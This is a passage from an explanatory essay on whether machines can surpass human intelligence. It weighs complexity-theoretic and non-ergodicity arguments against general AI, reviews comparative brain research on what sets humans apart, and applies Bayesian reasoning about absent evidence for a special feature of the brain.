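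They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has error-free records of what people do in different situations, as many as she can collect in the time available, and she may use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than her computer's memory allows, that meets this condition:

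Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of blind guessing. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The program only has to beat guessing by a small margin, ε(n), and Dr. Ingenia has to find such a program with only some modest probability, δ(n). Both quantities may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

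Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no tractable method can meet this standard, although it seems very low. A method is tractable if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Their Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Nobody knows a tractable method for any NP-hard problem, and whether one exists is the question of whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. The theorem therefore rules out a tractable method only if this belief is correct.

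The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of examples, each a string of n binary digits with a label of 0 or 1, and is guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which case holds, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is NP-hard.

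Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method on the examples, and test the resulting program on fresh ones. She would repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, a good predictor must exist, and if every attempt failed, there is very probably none. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions.

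Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They do not expect modelling abilities one at a time to solve this problem. If developers could build the parts and combine them quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

### Guerzhoy's reply

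*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. Dr. Ingenia's data are supposed to come from human behaviour, but in the proof she applies her method to the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern. A method that learns human behaviour quickly might fail on those examples, and then the reduction does not work. The theorem is correct if AI-by-Learning means learning from *any* source of data that a computer can imitate quickly. But then it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

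The proof does not depend on the data being about people. Guerzhoy points out that the same method could "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do that in 2012. The same reasoning would even "prove" that a machine cannot learn to sort dark pictures from bright ones.

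NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a problem, and particular cases can be easy. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard, but a computer can solve it quickly if every clause in the formula has only two variables. To show that human behaviour is hard to learn, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that it is one of the hard cases. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that finding proofs is inherently hard, but its argument concerns a decision problem with infinitely many instances, so it likewise does not show that any particular theorem is hard to prove.

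Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can easily repair the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The 2012 network did well on photographs partly because its design suited them. Another repair could use the fact that people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, whose results no observer could learn to predict. But a machine could match human intelligence without being able to predict those results. Guerzhoy concludes that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is hard to learn, without claiming to have shown that it is easy.

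Another reason to doubt the conclusion is that children learn to behave like humans by living among them for a few years. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain uses a method that can learn real human behaviour in a reasonable time. Evolution gave children useful inductive biases, and engineers may struggle to find equally good ones. How hard that would be is a serious practical question, but the Ingenia Theorem does not address it.

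In their 2026 paper *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim that the Sun will die before anyone creates general AI through machine learning. They accept that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" but deny that this can extend to human abilities in general. They restate the theorem without answering Guerzhoy's objection.

The theorem is also about behaving like people, whereas the argument that machines will surpass people is about performance. The theorem would be about performance if B_s were reinterpreted as the set of correct answers instead of the set of human ones. Guerzhoy's objection would still apply, because the correct answers to real questions do not follow an arbitrary pattern either.

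### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Van Rooij and colleagues write that learning behaviour of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone does not imply this. If P and NP are different, the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem grows faster than any fixed power of the input size, but it might grow only slightly faster. Researchers need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP to estimate how much time is needed.

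For about 25 years the usual choice was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three variables in each clause, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Its originators, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, gave their reactions in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Paturi was surprised, but thought the research built around the hypothesis would not simply disappear.

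The running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). For a formula with a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so the exponent falls from about 1,000,000 to about 270,000 if we ignore constants. No computer could run exp(270,000) steps. The running time grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of n, so the question of whether P equals NP remains open.

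This removes the support for any estimate of how long learning takes that relied on the hypothesis. It does not affect the proof that Perfect-vs-Chance and AI-by-Learning are NP-hard, because NP-hardness is a comparison between problems and does not depend on how long 3-SAT takes. Researchers could also adopt a slightly weaker hypothesis, such as that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^0.9) steps. That hypothesis is consistent with the new algorithm and would still make the worst cases intractable. The refutation therefore does little to weaken the Ingenia Theorem. Guerzhoy's objection is much more damaging, because it would apply even if the worst cases took exponential time.

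### Landgrebe and Smith on non-ergodic systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general AI is mathematically impossible. A computer can only execute algorithms, they say, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, by which they mean one that keeps evolving, depends on its context and never settles into equilibrium. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce what people do, however fast the computer is.

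The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Picture a system that moves from one state to the next according to a rule T. It is ergodic if its possible states do not divide into separate regions that it can never leave. More exactly, any set of states that the rule maps onto itself must have a probability of either 0 or 1. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that in an ergodic system

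lim (n → ∞) (1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) = E[f], summing over k = 0 to n − 1.

The left side is the long-run average of some quantity f in a single system that starts in state x, and the right side is the average of f over all possible states. So in an ergodic system, watching one example for long enough gives the same average as looking at a huge number of examples at once. In a non-ergodic system the two averages can differ, and what happens to one example may depend on where it started and what has happened to it since.

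Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The two factors average 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But over many rounds a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

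Suppose many people start with $100 each. After two rounds, a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three quarters of the players have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all the average.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Developers train a system to make few errors on a set of examples and hope it will make few errors on later cases. Statistical theory guarantees this only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. People and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the later cases will always differ from the training data and that good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

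Their own example shows that this does not follow from non-ergodicity alone. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two multiplications describe it completely and a computer can simulate it. A machine could learn the two factors from past rounds, and they would hold in future rounds because the rule never changes. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems. But then the difficulty comes from the world changing in ways that past data do not reveal. That is a real problem, and AI systems often fail in unfamiliar conditions. Still, the lack of a guarantee does not make success impossible, and people have no guarantee that their past experience will keep serving them either.

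### Do neural networks or simulations answer them?

Some defenders of AI reply with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and other mathematicians proved in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error, a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can match the function to within that margin if the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it.

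Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. They are right, and the same gap separates the claim that machines *could* match people from the claim that they *will*. They also object that the theorem covers fixed functions on a limited range of inputs, whereas people live in an open world and may respond differently to the same situation on different days. Counting a person's history as part of the input partly answers this objection, because the same question asked after a quarrel becomes a different input. But the input then keeps growing, and the theorem does not specify how large the network would have to be. The theorem removes one reason why neural networks might fail, but it is not evidence that they will succeed.

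Another reply relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle about simulating physical systems. Landgrebe and Smith object that simulating a brain would require the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the brain's surroundings, which nobody can obtain. Their objection is weaker against Chalmers's argument, which relies on approximate emulation.

They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But a living person also follows only one path of such a system. A good doctor doesn't need to predict the whole future of the world, and a simulated doctor who treated patients equally well would match the original.

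### Why would brains escape the limit?

Landgrebe and Smith agree that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they consider this ability to be intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they do not attribute it to a soul. At least one kind of physical system, the brain, can therefore do what they think no machine will ever do.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a brain is itself a complex system and does not have to run a mathematical model, whereas a computer can do nothing else. But evolution had no model of the brain or of its future surroundings, and it still produced brains that cope. The brain does not contain a complete model of the world either. People manage with partial knowledge and correct their mistakes as they go, and evolution and a long childhood have prepared them well. Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers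 can run partial models of complex systems, including language models. They would need to show that partial knowledge, which is enough for people, can never be enough for a machine.

They do offer one reason to think that intelligence depends on all of the brain's processes working together, which is that drugs and neurological diseases that disturb only part of the brain's activity can badly impair a person's thinking. This is good evidence that human brains need their parts, but much weaker evidence about machines built in another way, just as a bird with damaged feathers may be unable to fly although aeroplanes fly without feathers.

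Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training data. AI systems' solutions to open mathematical problems are one test of this prediction. Even if they were right about every program that runs on a digital computer, engineers might build a different kind of machine that was itself a complex system, perhaps out of living cells. To rule out every machine, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify a special feature of the brain. Being a complex system cannot be that feature, because they say that all of inanimate nature consists of complex systems too.

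## Brain research on what sets humans apart

One way to look for a special feature in the human brain is to compare it with the brains of other animals. Chimpanzees are a useful comparison because they are closely related to humans but don't talk or prove theorems. Researchers have found many differences between the two species' brains. Most are differences in amount, rather than a part, cell or gene that chimpanzees lack, and there is no agreement about which of them explain human intelligence.

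### How to count neurons

For years textbooks said that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. When the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists about these figures in 2007, none could name the original source. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that before that year nobody had directly estimated the number of neurons in a whole human brain.

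The traditional method, stereology, is to count cells in samples of thin slices and extrapolate to the whole. This is difficult because some regions have far more densely packed cells than others. Herculano-Houzel and Lent's method, the isotropic fractionator, avoids the problem by turning the brain into an even soup. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the steps:

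1. Cut the preserved brain into pieces and weigh each one.
2. Grind each piece in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remain. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei is the number of cells.
3. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count them in four tiny samples under a microscope. Multiply the average by the total volume.
4. Add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei to see what share of them belong to neurons.

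If a millilitre of the liquid contains a million nuclei, there are 50 millilitres, and 40% of the nuclei belong to neurons, the piece had 20 million neurons.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's group first counted neurons in rodents and monkeys. Larger rodent brains have both more and larger neurons, so brain mass grows roughly as N^1.55, where N is the number of neurons. In primates, neurons stay about the same size as their number grows, and the exponent is only 1.06. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 35 times heavier but a primate brain only about 11 times heavier. A capuchin monkey's brain is smaller than that of a capybara, a giant rodent, but has 3.7 billion neurons to the capybara's 1.6 billion.

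Based on how the number of neurons increases with brain weight in primates, a 1.5-kilogram primate brain should have 93 billion neurons. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted the neurons in four men's brains of about that weight and found an average of 86 billion, along with about as many other cells. A rodent brain of the same weight would have only 12 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel therefore calls the human brain, the largest of any primate's, a scaled-up primate brain.

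Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 mammal species and found that primates fit more neurons into a cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) of a given size than other mammals, which all follow the same scaling rule. Monkeys share this advantage, so it cannot be what separates humans from them.

Other supposedly special features of the human brain have also turned out to be ordinary. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals. The prefrontal region, which people use for planning and abstract thought, has the same proportion of neurons in humans as in other primates, according to a study by Herculano-Houzel's group that Neuroscience News reported in *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. The human brain uses about a quarter of the body's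 energy because it has so many neurons. Each neuron uses about the same amount of energy in a mouse, a baboon and a person, according to Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013).

The primate rule predicts 25 billion neurons in the human cortex, but the average count was 16 billion. This shortfall doesn't support the claim that the human brain has something extra.

### Elephants and whales

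If the number of neurons explains human intelligence, animals with bigger brains should have fewer neurons than humans. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex was more than twice as heavy as a human one but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many. They suggest that the huge cerebellum may process signals from the trunk or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. They conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex, rather than the whole brain, accounts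 for human abilities. This is plausible, but they settled on the cortex after the prediction about whole brains had failed, so the conclusion needs testing on other animals.

| Brain | Mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion | Average of four men |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion | Total predicted from the primate rule |
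| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion | 9 billion | Total predicted from the primate rule |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | One animal |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | Half of one brain, doubled |

Whales are the hardest case for the idea that humans owe their abilities to their number of cortical neurons. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen and colleagues (2014) used stereology, which estimates totals from tissue samples, on ten long-finned pilot whales. They found an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the layered part that makes up most of the cortex. That is almost twice the stereological estimate for humans. If this estimate is right, the number of cortical neurons does not explain why only humans can do things like build telescopes.

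Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the pilot whale count is badly wrong, since their scaling rule predicts only about 3 billion cortical neurons for that species. They also counted 3.2 billion in the minke whale using the isotropic fractionator, where an earlier study using stereology had estimated 12.8 billion. They suspect the earlier researchers sampled too little tissue. Their minke whale count comes from half of one brain, but a fourfold disagreement is too large to be explained by individual differences, so at least one of the methods must be inaccurate for whales.

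The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is also uncertain. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that, because the figure comes from only four brains, the true average for men could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, suggests an average between 61 and 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but Goriely thinks the gap remains unexplained. Lent, whose group produced the lower figure, replied to such criticisms in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The dispute matters little here because none of these averages suggests that the human brain is anything other than a large primate brain.

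Even a perfect count would show only that neuron number and intelligence are correlated across species. That correlation doesn't extend to differences between people. The number of cortical neurons in healthy adults varied by 100% or more in each of three studies that *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) reviews. Herculano-Houzel warns against ranking people's intelligence by brain size.

### Greater capacity instead of a new ability

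More neurons could make people more intelligent by letting them handle more information at once. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that people differ from other primates mainly in information capacity, which is how much information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one new ability, such as grammar or inferring what others are thinking.

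Their central claim is that a gradual increase in capacity can produce what looks like a new skill. For example, an animal might watch a light flash in two colours, A and B, in the order ABAB. If it can remember only two flashes, it has AB, in which nothing repeats. With three it has ABA, which might continue in any number of ways. With four it has ABAB and can notice that AB has occurred twice, so it can expect AB again. To an observer, an animal that remembers four flashes would seem to understand repetition and one that remembers three would not, although their memories differ by only one flash.

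Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that would produce a sequence. For "abbabbabb" the rule is to write "abb" three times. A sequence has a pattern when its rule is shorter than the sequence itself. Very short sequences generally have no shorter rule, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. The model began to find patterns once its memory could hold more than four or five items. Analogies have a similar threshold, because seeing that a dog is to a wolf as a cat is to a cougar requires keeping four animals in mind.

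They also cite a result from the theory of computation. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than log(log(n)) as its input, of length n, gets longer, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, those a machine can check with a fixed amount of memory. It can check that a string alternates between A and B, because it only needs to remember the last letter, but not that a string of any length consists of some As followed by equally many Bs, because it would have to keep count. This shows that more memory can bring a new kind of ability. But the theorem is about how memory grows with ever longer inputs, so we can't use it to find where the threshold lies for an animal.

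Animal studies suggest that humans learn faster than other animals even when the task has nothing to do with language or social life. In one task, subjects find food by picking the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to get it right 90% of the time and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 203. When the task was to tell sequences apart, people reached 90% accuracy in 30 trials and macaques in 400. A special adaptation for grammar would not explain why children learn the wooden-object task faster.

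Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly and that different tasks give different measures of it. If researchers infer an animal's capacity from its performance, they cannot then use capacity to explain that performance. Nobody has yet shown that raising capacity alone produces the abilities in question. Chimpanzees are also a puzzle for the theory, because after a year of practice some could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people. So being able to hold four items is not enough for human thought, although chimpanzees do much worse than people on most other memory tests.

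Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the extra capacity to a denser cortex, but Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts show that density hardly differs between smaller and larger primate brains. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory could still be right, since humans do have more neurons, and a larger number could provide the capacity just as well.

### Language and recursion

Many linguists think that humans gained something more specific. In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the part of language found only in humans may be recursion, the ability to apply a rule to its own results. For example, "it is raining" can go inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", which can go inside a longer sentence, with no fixed limit. In a later version of the theory, the basic operation joins two elements into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. "Ate" and "marshmallows" form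 one unit, which then combines with "Wendy". Some supporters think that a single mutation made this possible. Such an operation can't exist in part, so the theory explains why no other animal has a partial grammar.

To compare how an ape and a child learn language, researchers gave a bonobo and a child similar experience with spoken English and a keyboard of symbols. When both were about two years old, the child's utterances grew over nine months from an average of 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". But he had trouble with longer requests that joined two things, such as giving someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

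A supporter of the recursion theory can say that the bonobo used word order without acquiring grammar, while Cantlon and Piantadosi say that he ran out of memory. Another experiment fits their view somewhat better than the recursion theory. Researchers taught sequences of symbols to adults from an Indigenous Amazonian group, American adults and children, and macaques. The training sequences could be interpreted as having some symbols nested inside others or as simply following a certain order. People tended to choose nesting, and children with better working memory were more likely to do so. Macaques chose nesting only after extra training, and crows later did at least as well as macaques. Still, animals can often solve such tasks with simple tricks, so success does not prove that they use recursion.

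Critics also raise a weak objection, that people are bad at recursion. Hardly anyone understands "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" at first hearing, but someone with a pencil can work it out, and a computer running a recursive program can run out of memory too. A more serious objection is that linguists disagree about whether all languages embed sentences and whether any innate rules of grammar exist. In any case, recursion is not special in the sense that matters for premise 2, since programmers have written recursive programs for more than sixty years.

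### Social learning and accumulated culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the difference lies largely outside the individual brain. In his view, people are not impressively clever on their own, but they learn from others so faithfully that knowledge builds up over generations, until a group has tools and habits that no member could have invented. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861 and died for lack of knowledge, not intelligence, in a place where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years.

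In the best-known test of this idea, published in 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and cause, but they were much better at social ones, such as learning a solution by watching. If humans simply had more general capacity, the children should have done better at both kinds of problem.

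Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that differences in capacity can explain this kind of evidence. Children and apes perform similarly on many tasks until about age three, and the two researchers think children then do better because they have more capacity. Learning by watching may also require more capacity than learning alone, because the learner cannot choose the pace. They cite a study in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box from others, but only children aged three and four learned the third. They think three stages were too much information for the animals. But the children in that study also taught one another, as we would expect from Henrich's account.

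The two explanations are compatible. A species needs a good memory to benefit much from culture, and culture makes a good memory more useful. Several versions of the cultural theory already include a general increase in learning and memory. Researchers still disagree about whether evolution also gave children special social instincts, such as a drive to share attention, and how much these contribute. Cantlon and Piantadosi think such instincts mainly affect how often a child encounters something to learn. They point out that apes raised with plenty of human company still do not learn what a child learns.

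### Wiring and genes

Humans might also differ in how their neurons are connected. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) proposes that a few genetic changes enlarged the brain, which in turn changed its wiring. The cortex covers about 105 square centimetres in each half of a macaque's brain and about 970 in each half of a human's. Researchers have divided the macaque cortex into 129 areas and each half of the human cortex into more than 180. In a larger brain, connecting every part to every other would take too much wiring, so connections are sparser and areas more specialised. The human brain also grows about fivefold after birth and keeps rearranging its connections for 15 years or more, while the child absorbs a language and a culture.

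The genetic evidence suggests that small changes had large effects. Humans have about as many protein-coding genes as mice, and Changeux and colleagues find no gene that by itself explains language or any other human ability. Even FOXP2, known for its link to speech, belongs to a large set of genes that other primates share. Genes that change how the brain grows are more likely candidates. Humans have extra copies of NOTCH2NL, SRGAP2 and ARHGAP11B, which all affect the development of the cortex, and these duplications seem to have happened after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

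Researchers gave rhesus monkeys the human version of MCPH1, a gene that helps control brain size. The monkeys' neurons matured more slowly, as human neurons do, and their working memory improved. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between species because the researchers changed the gene themselves. But Cantlon and Piantadosi would also predict better working memory, so the result does not favour the wiring theory over theirs.

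Changeux and colleagues call their proposal a "working hypothesis". Much of what researchers know about human brain wiring comes from other animals or from scans that track the movement of water in the brain, which reveal nerve fibres only indirectly. The most important comparison is with chimpanzees, and *Evolutionary signatures in deep white matter architecture* (2026) notes that fine differences between human and chimpanzee connections remain hard to study.

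### Are human neurons unusual?

Finally, researchers have looked for differences inside the neurons. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on living brain tissue that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy or brain tumours. Researchers can keep slices of this tissue working long enough to record from single cells, and they compare the recordings with those from mice and rats.

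Human neurons are faster and steadier than rodent neurons. Their maximum firing rate averages 338 impulses a second, compared with 215 for mouse neurons. After 200 impulses in quick succession, a human neuron's impulses still rise at 75% of their original speed, compared with 56% for a rodent neuron's. Human neurons can follow inputs that vary up to 1,000 times a second, while mouse neurons can follow only up to 100 or 200. Human synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another, also recover sooner after heavy use. In one type of connection, each contact zone has about six sites for releasing chemical signals in humans, compared with fewer than two in rats.

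Human neurons also differ in shape. In one part of the cortex, dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, are about twice as long in humans as in rodents and have more branches near the cell body. In *Of mice and men* (2025), Lida Kanari and colleagues argue that this makes human networks more complex even though the neurons are further apart. They estimated the networks by finding the points where neurons come close enough to connect and assuming that a random half of these points are real synapses. Some theorists go further and suggest, mainly on the basis of models, that one human neuron can do the work of a small network because its branches process signals separately.

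These measurements show that human neurons differ from those of mice and rats, but not that they differ from those of chimpanzees. Some of the properties may belong to all primates, or to all large brains. Researchers thought that an earlier candidate, the spindle-shaped von Economo neuron, existed only in humans and great apes, until others found it in whales and elephants. The tissue also comes from patients with brain disease, although Tore and colleagues think it keeps its normal properties. Even if some of these properties prove uniquely human, faster firing and more branches improve on what other neurons do, and nobody has shown that they make possible an ability that a machine could not have.

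### What comparisons between species can show

All these studies compare animals, so they can only find features that some animals have and others lack. This is the right way to explain why people outdo chimpanzees. If the difference is mostly that humans have more neurons, more memory and a longer childhood among knowledgeable adults, then engineers who had built a machine equal to a chimpanzee might need no new ingredient to reach the human level. But they would first have to build that machine, and a chimpanzee can climb through a forest, recognise its rivals and learn from a few examples. Our ancestors' brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years before the human line began, and comparing humans with apes can't show how hard that earlier part was.

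Comparing humans with more distantly related animals can rule out more brain features as necessary for a given ability. Crows make tools without the six-layered cortex that mammals have, so toolmaking doesn't require one. But crows, octopuses and people all think with living cells that exchange chemical signals and change as they learn. If one of these shared features is essential to intelligence and no machine can have or replace it, comparing animals can't show that, because they all have it. Researchers would have to compare brains with something that lacks the feature, such as a computer.

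## What the failure to find a special feature shows

Premise 2 is that the human brain has no special feature. Most of the evidence for this so far is that nobody has found one, either by studying brains or by doing mathematics. That evidence is stronger the more likely researchers were to find a special feature if one existed.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

An argument from ignorance concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Textbooks have called this a fallacy since John Locke, but the psychologists Oaksford and Bayindir point out that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) explains the discrepancy by treating these arguments as probabilistic. On this account, arguments of this form can be strong or weak, and the textbook examples are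 weak ones.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011), the philosopher Christopher Stephens worked out when a lack of evidence for something is evidence against it. The absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left some. The reasoning works whenever the missing evidence was more likely to turn up if the thing existed than if it did not. It fails if nobody looked at the snow, or if someone staying in the cabin always covers up bear tracks.

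Finding something and failing to find it cannot both be evidence for the same view. The forum post *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives the example of Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, who told a congressional hearing in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. If sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be at least slight evidence against one. Similarly, someone who would have counted the discovery of a special feature as evidence for their view cannot treat the failure to find one as a sign that it is deeply hidden.

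Stephens's argument shows which way our beliefs should move but not how far. For that we need two numbers. Let u be the probability, before any research, that a special feature exists, and let d be the chance that research would have found it by now if it does. Assume that researchers never "find" a special feature that isn't there. Then they can have found nothing in two ways. Either the feature exists and they missed it, which has probability u(1 − d), or it does not exist, which has probability 1 − u. These add up to 1 − ud, so the probability that a special feature exists, given that nobody has found one, is

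u(1 − d) / (1 − ud).

If u is 0.3 and d is 0.2, the result is 0.24/0.94, or about 0.26, so the search has hardly changed anything. If d is 0.9, the result is 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04.

| Probability before the search (u) | After a poor search (d = 0.2) | After a fair search (d = 0.5) | After a thorough search (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

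Someone who begins almost sure that people have a special feature can still think it about as likely as not after a thorough search.

### How thorough has the search been?

For brain research, d is probably low. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and says that nobody knows how it works. Dozens of conflicting theories try to explain what the layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of them were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did what the cortex does, but existing simulations are only toy models.

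A neuroscientist might look at a special feature of the brain and not recognise it as special, because looking at it would not show that no machine could have or replace it. Establishing that would take an argument from physics or mathematics, such as Penrose's, or a long record of engineers failing to match some ability.

Researchers have also searched some places much better than others. Shipwreck hunters use the same formula, and when they find nothing in one part of the seabed, the wreck is more likely to be elsewhere. Suppose the initial probability of 0.3 consists of 0.1 for a feature in the brain's overall anatomy, where d is 0.9, and 0.2 for one in the chemistry inside cells, where d is 0.1. After a search that finds nothing, the total falls only to about 0.21, nearly all of it for the chemistry. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic, because neuroscientists have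 weighed whole brains and counted their cells but know much less about what the molecules in each cell contribute to thought.

So the failure of brain research to find a special feature should not change anyone's estimate by much. Anyone who thinks such a feature is unlikely has to rely mainly on a low u, and so on the reasons for thinking that a computer could simulate any physical system.

Engineering is a better test of whether a task needs a special feature. When a machine performs a task as well as people do, we know that the task needs no such feature, even if we understand little about the brain. But these successes show nothing about tasks that machines cannot yet do. Repeated failure by capable engineers at one of those tasks is some evidence that it does need a special feature.

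### Special, missing and dispensable features

A human ability that machines lack need not depend on a special feature. It may depend on a missing feature, which machines could have but nobody yet knows how to build, or on a dispensable feature, which machines can do without.

Only a special feature defeats the argument that machines will surpass people. A missing feature delays that outcome and makes the argument depend more on premise 5, that progress continues long enough. A dispensable feature affects neither the argument nor the timing.

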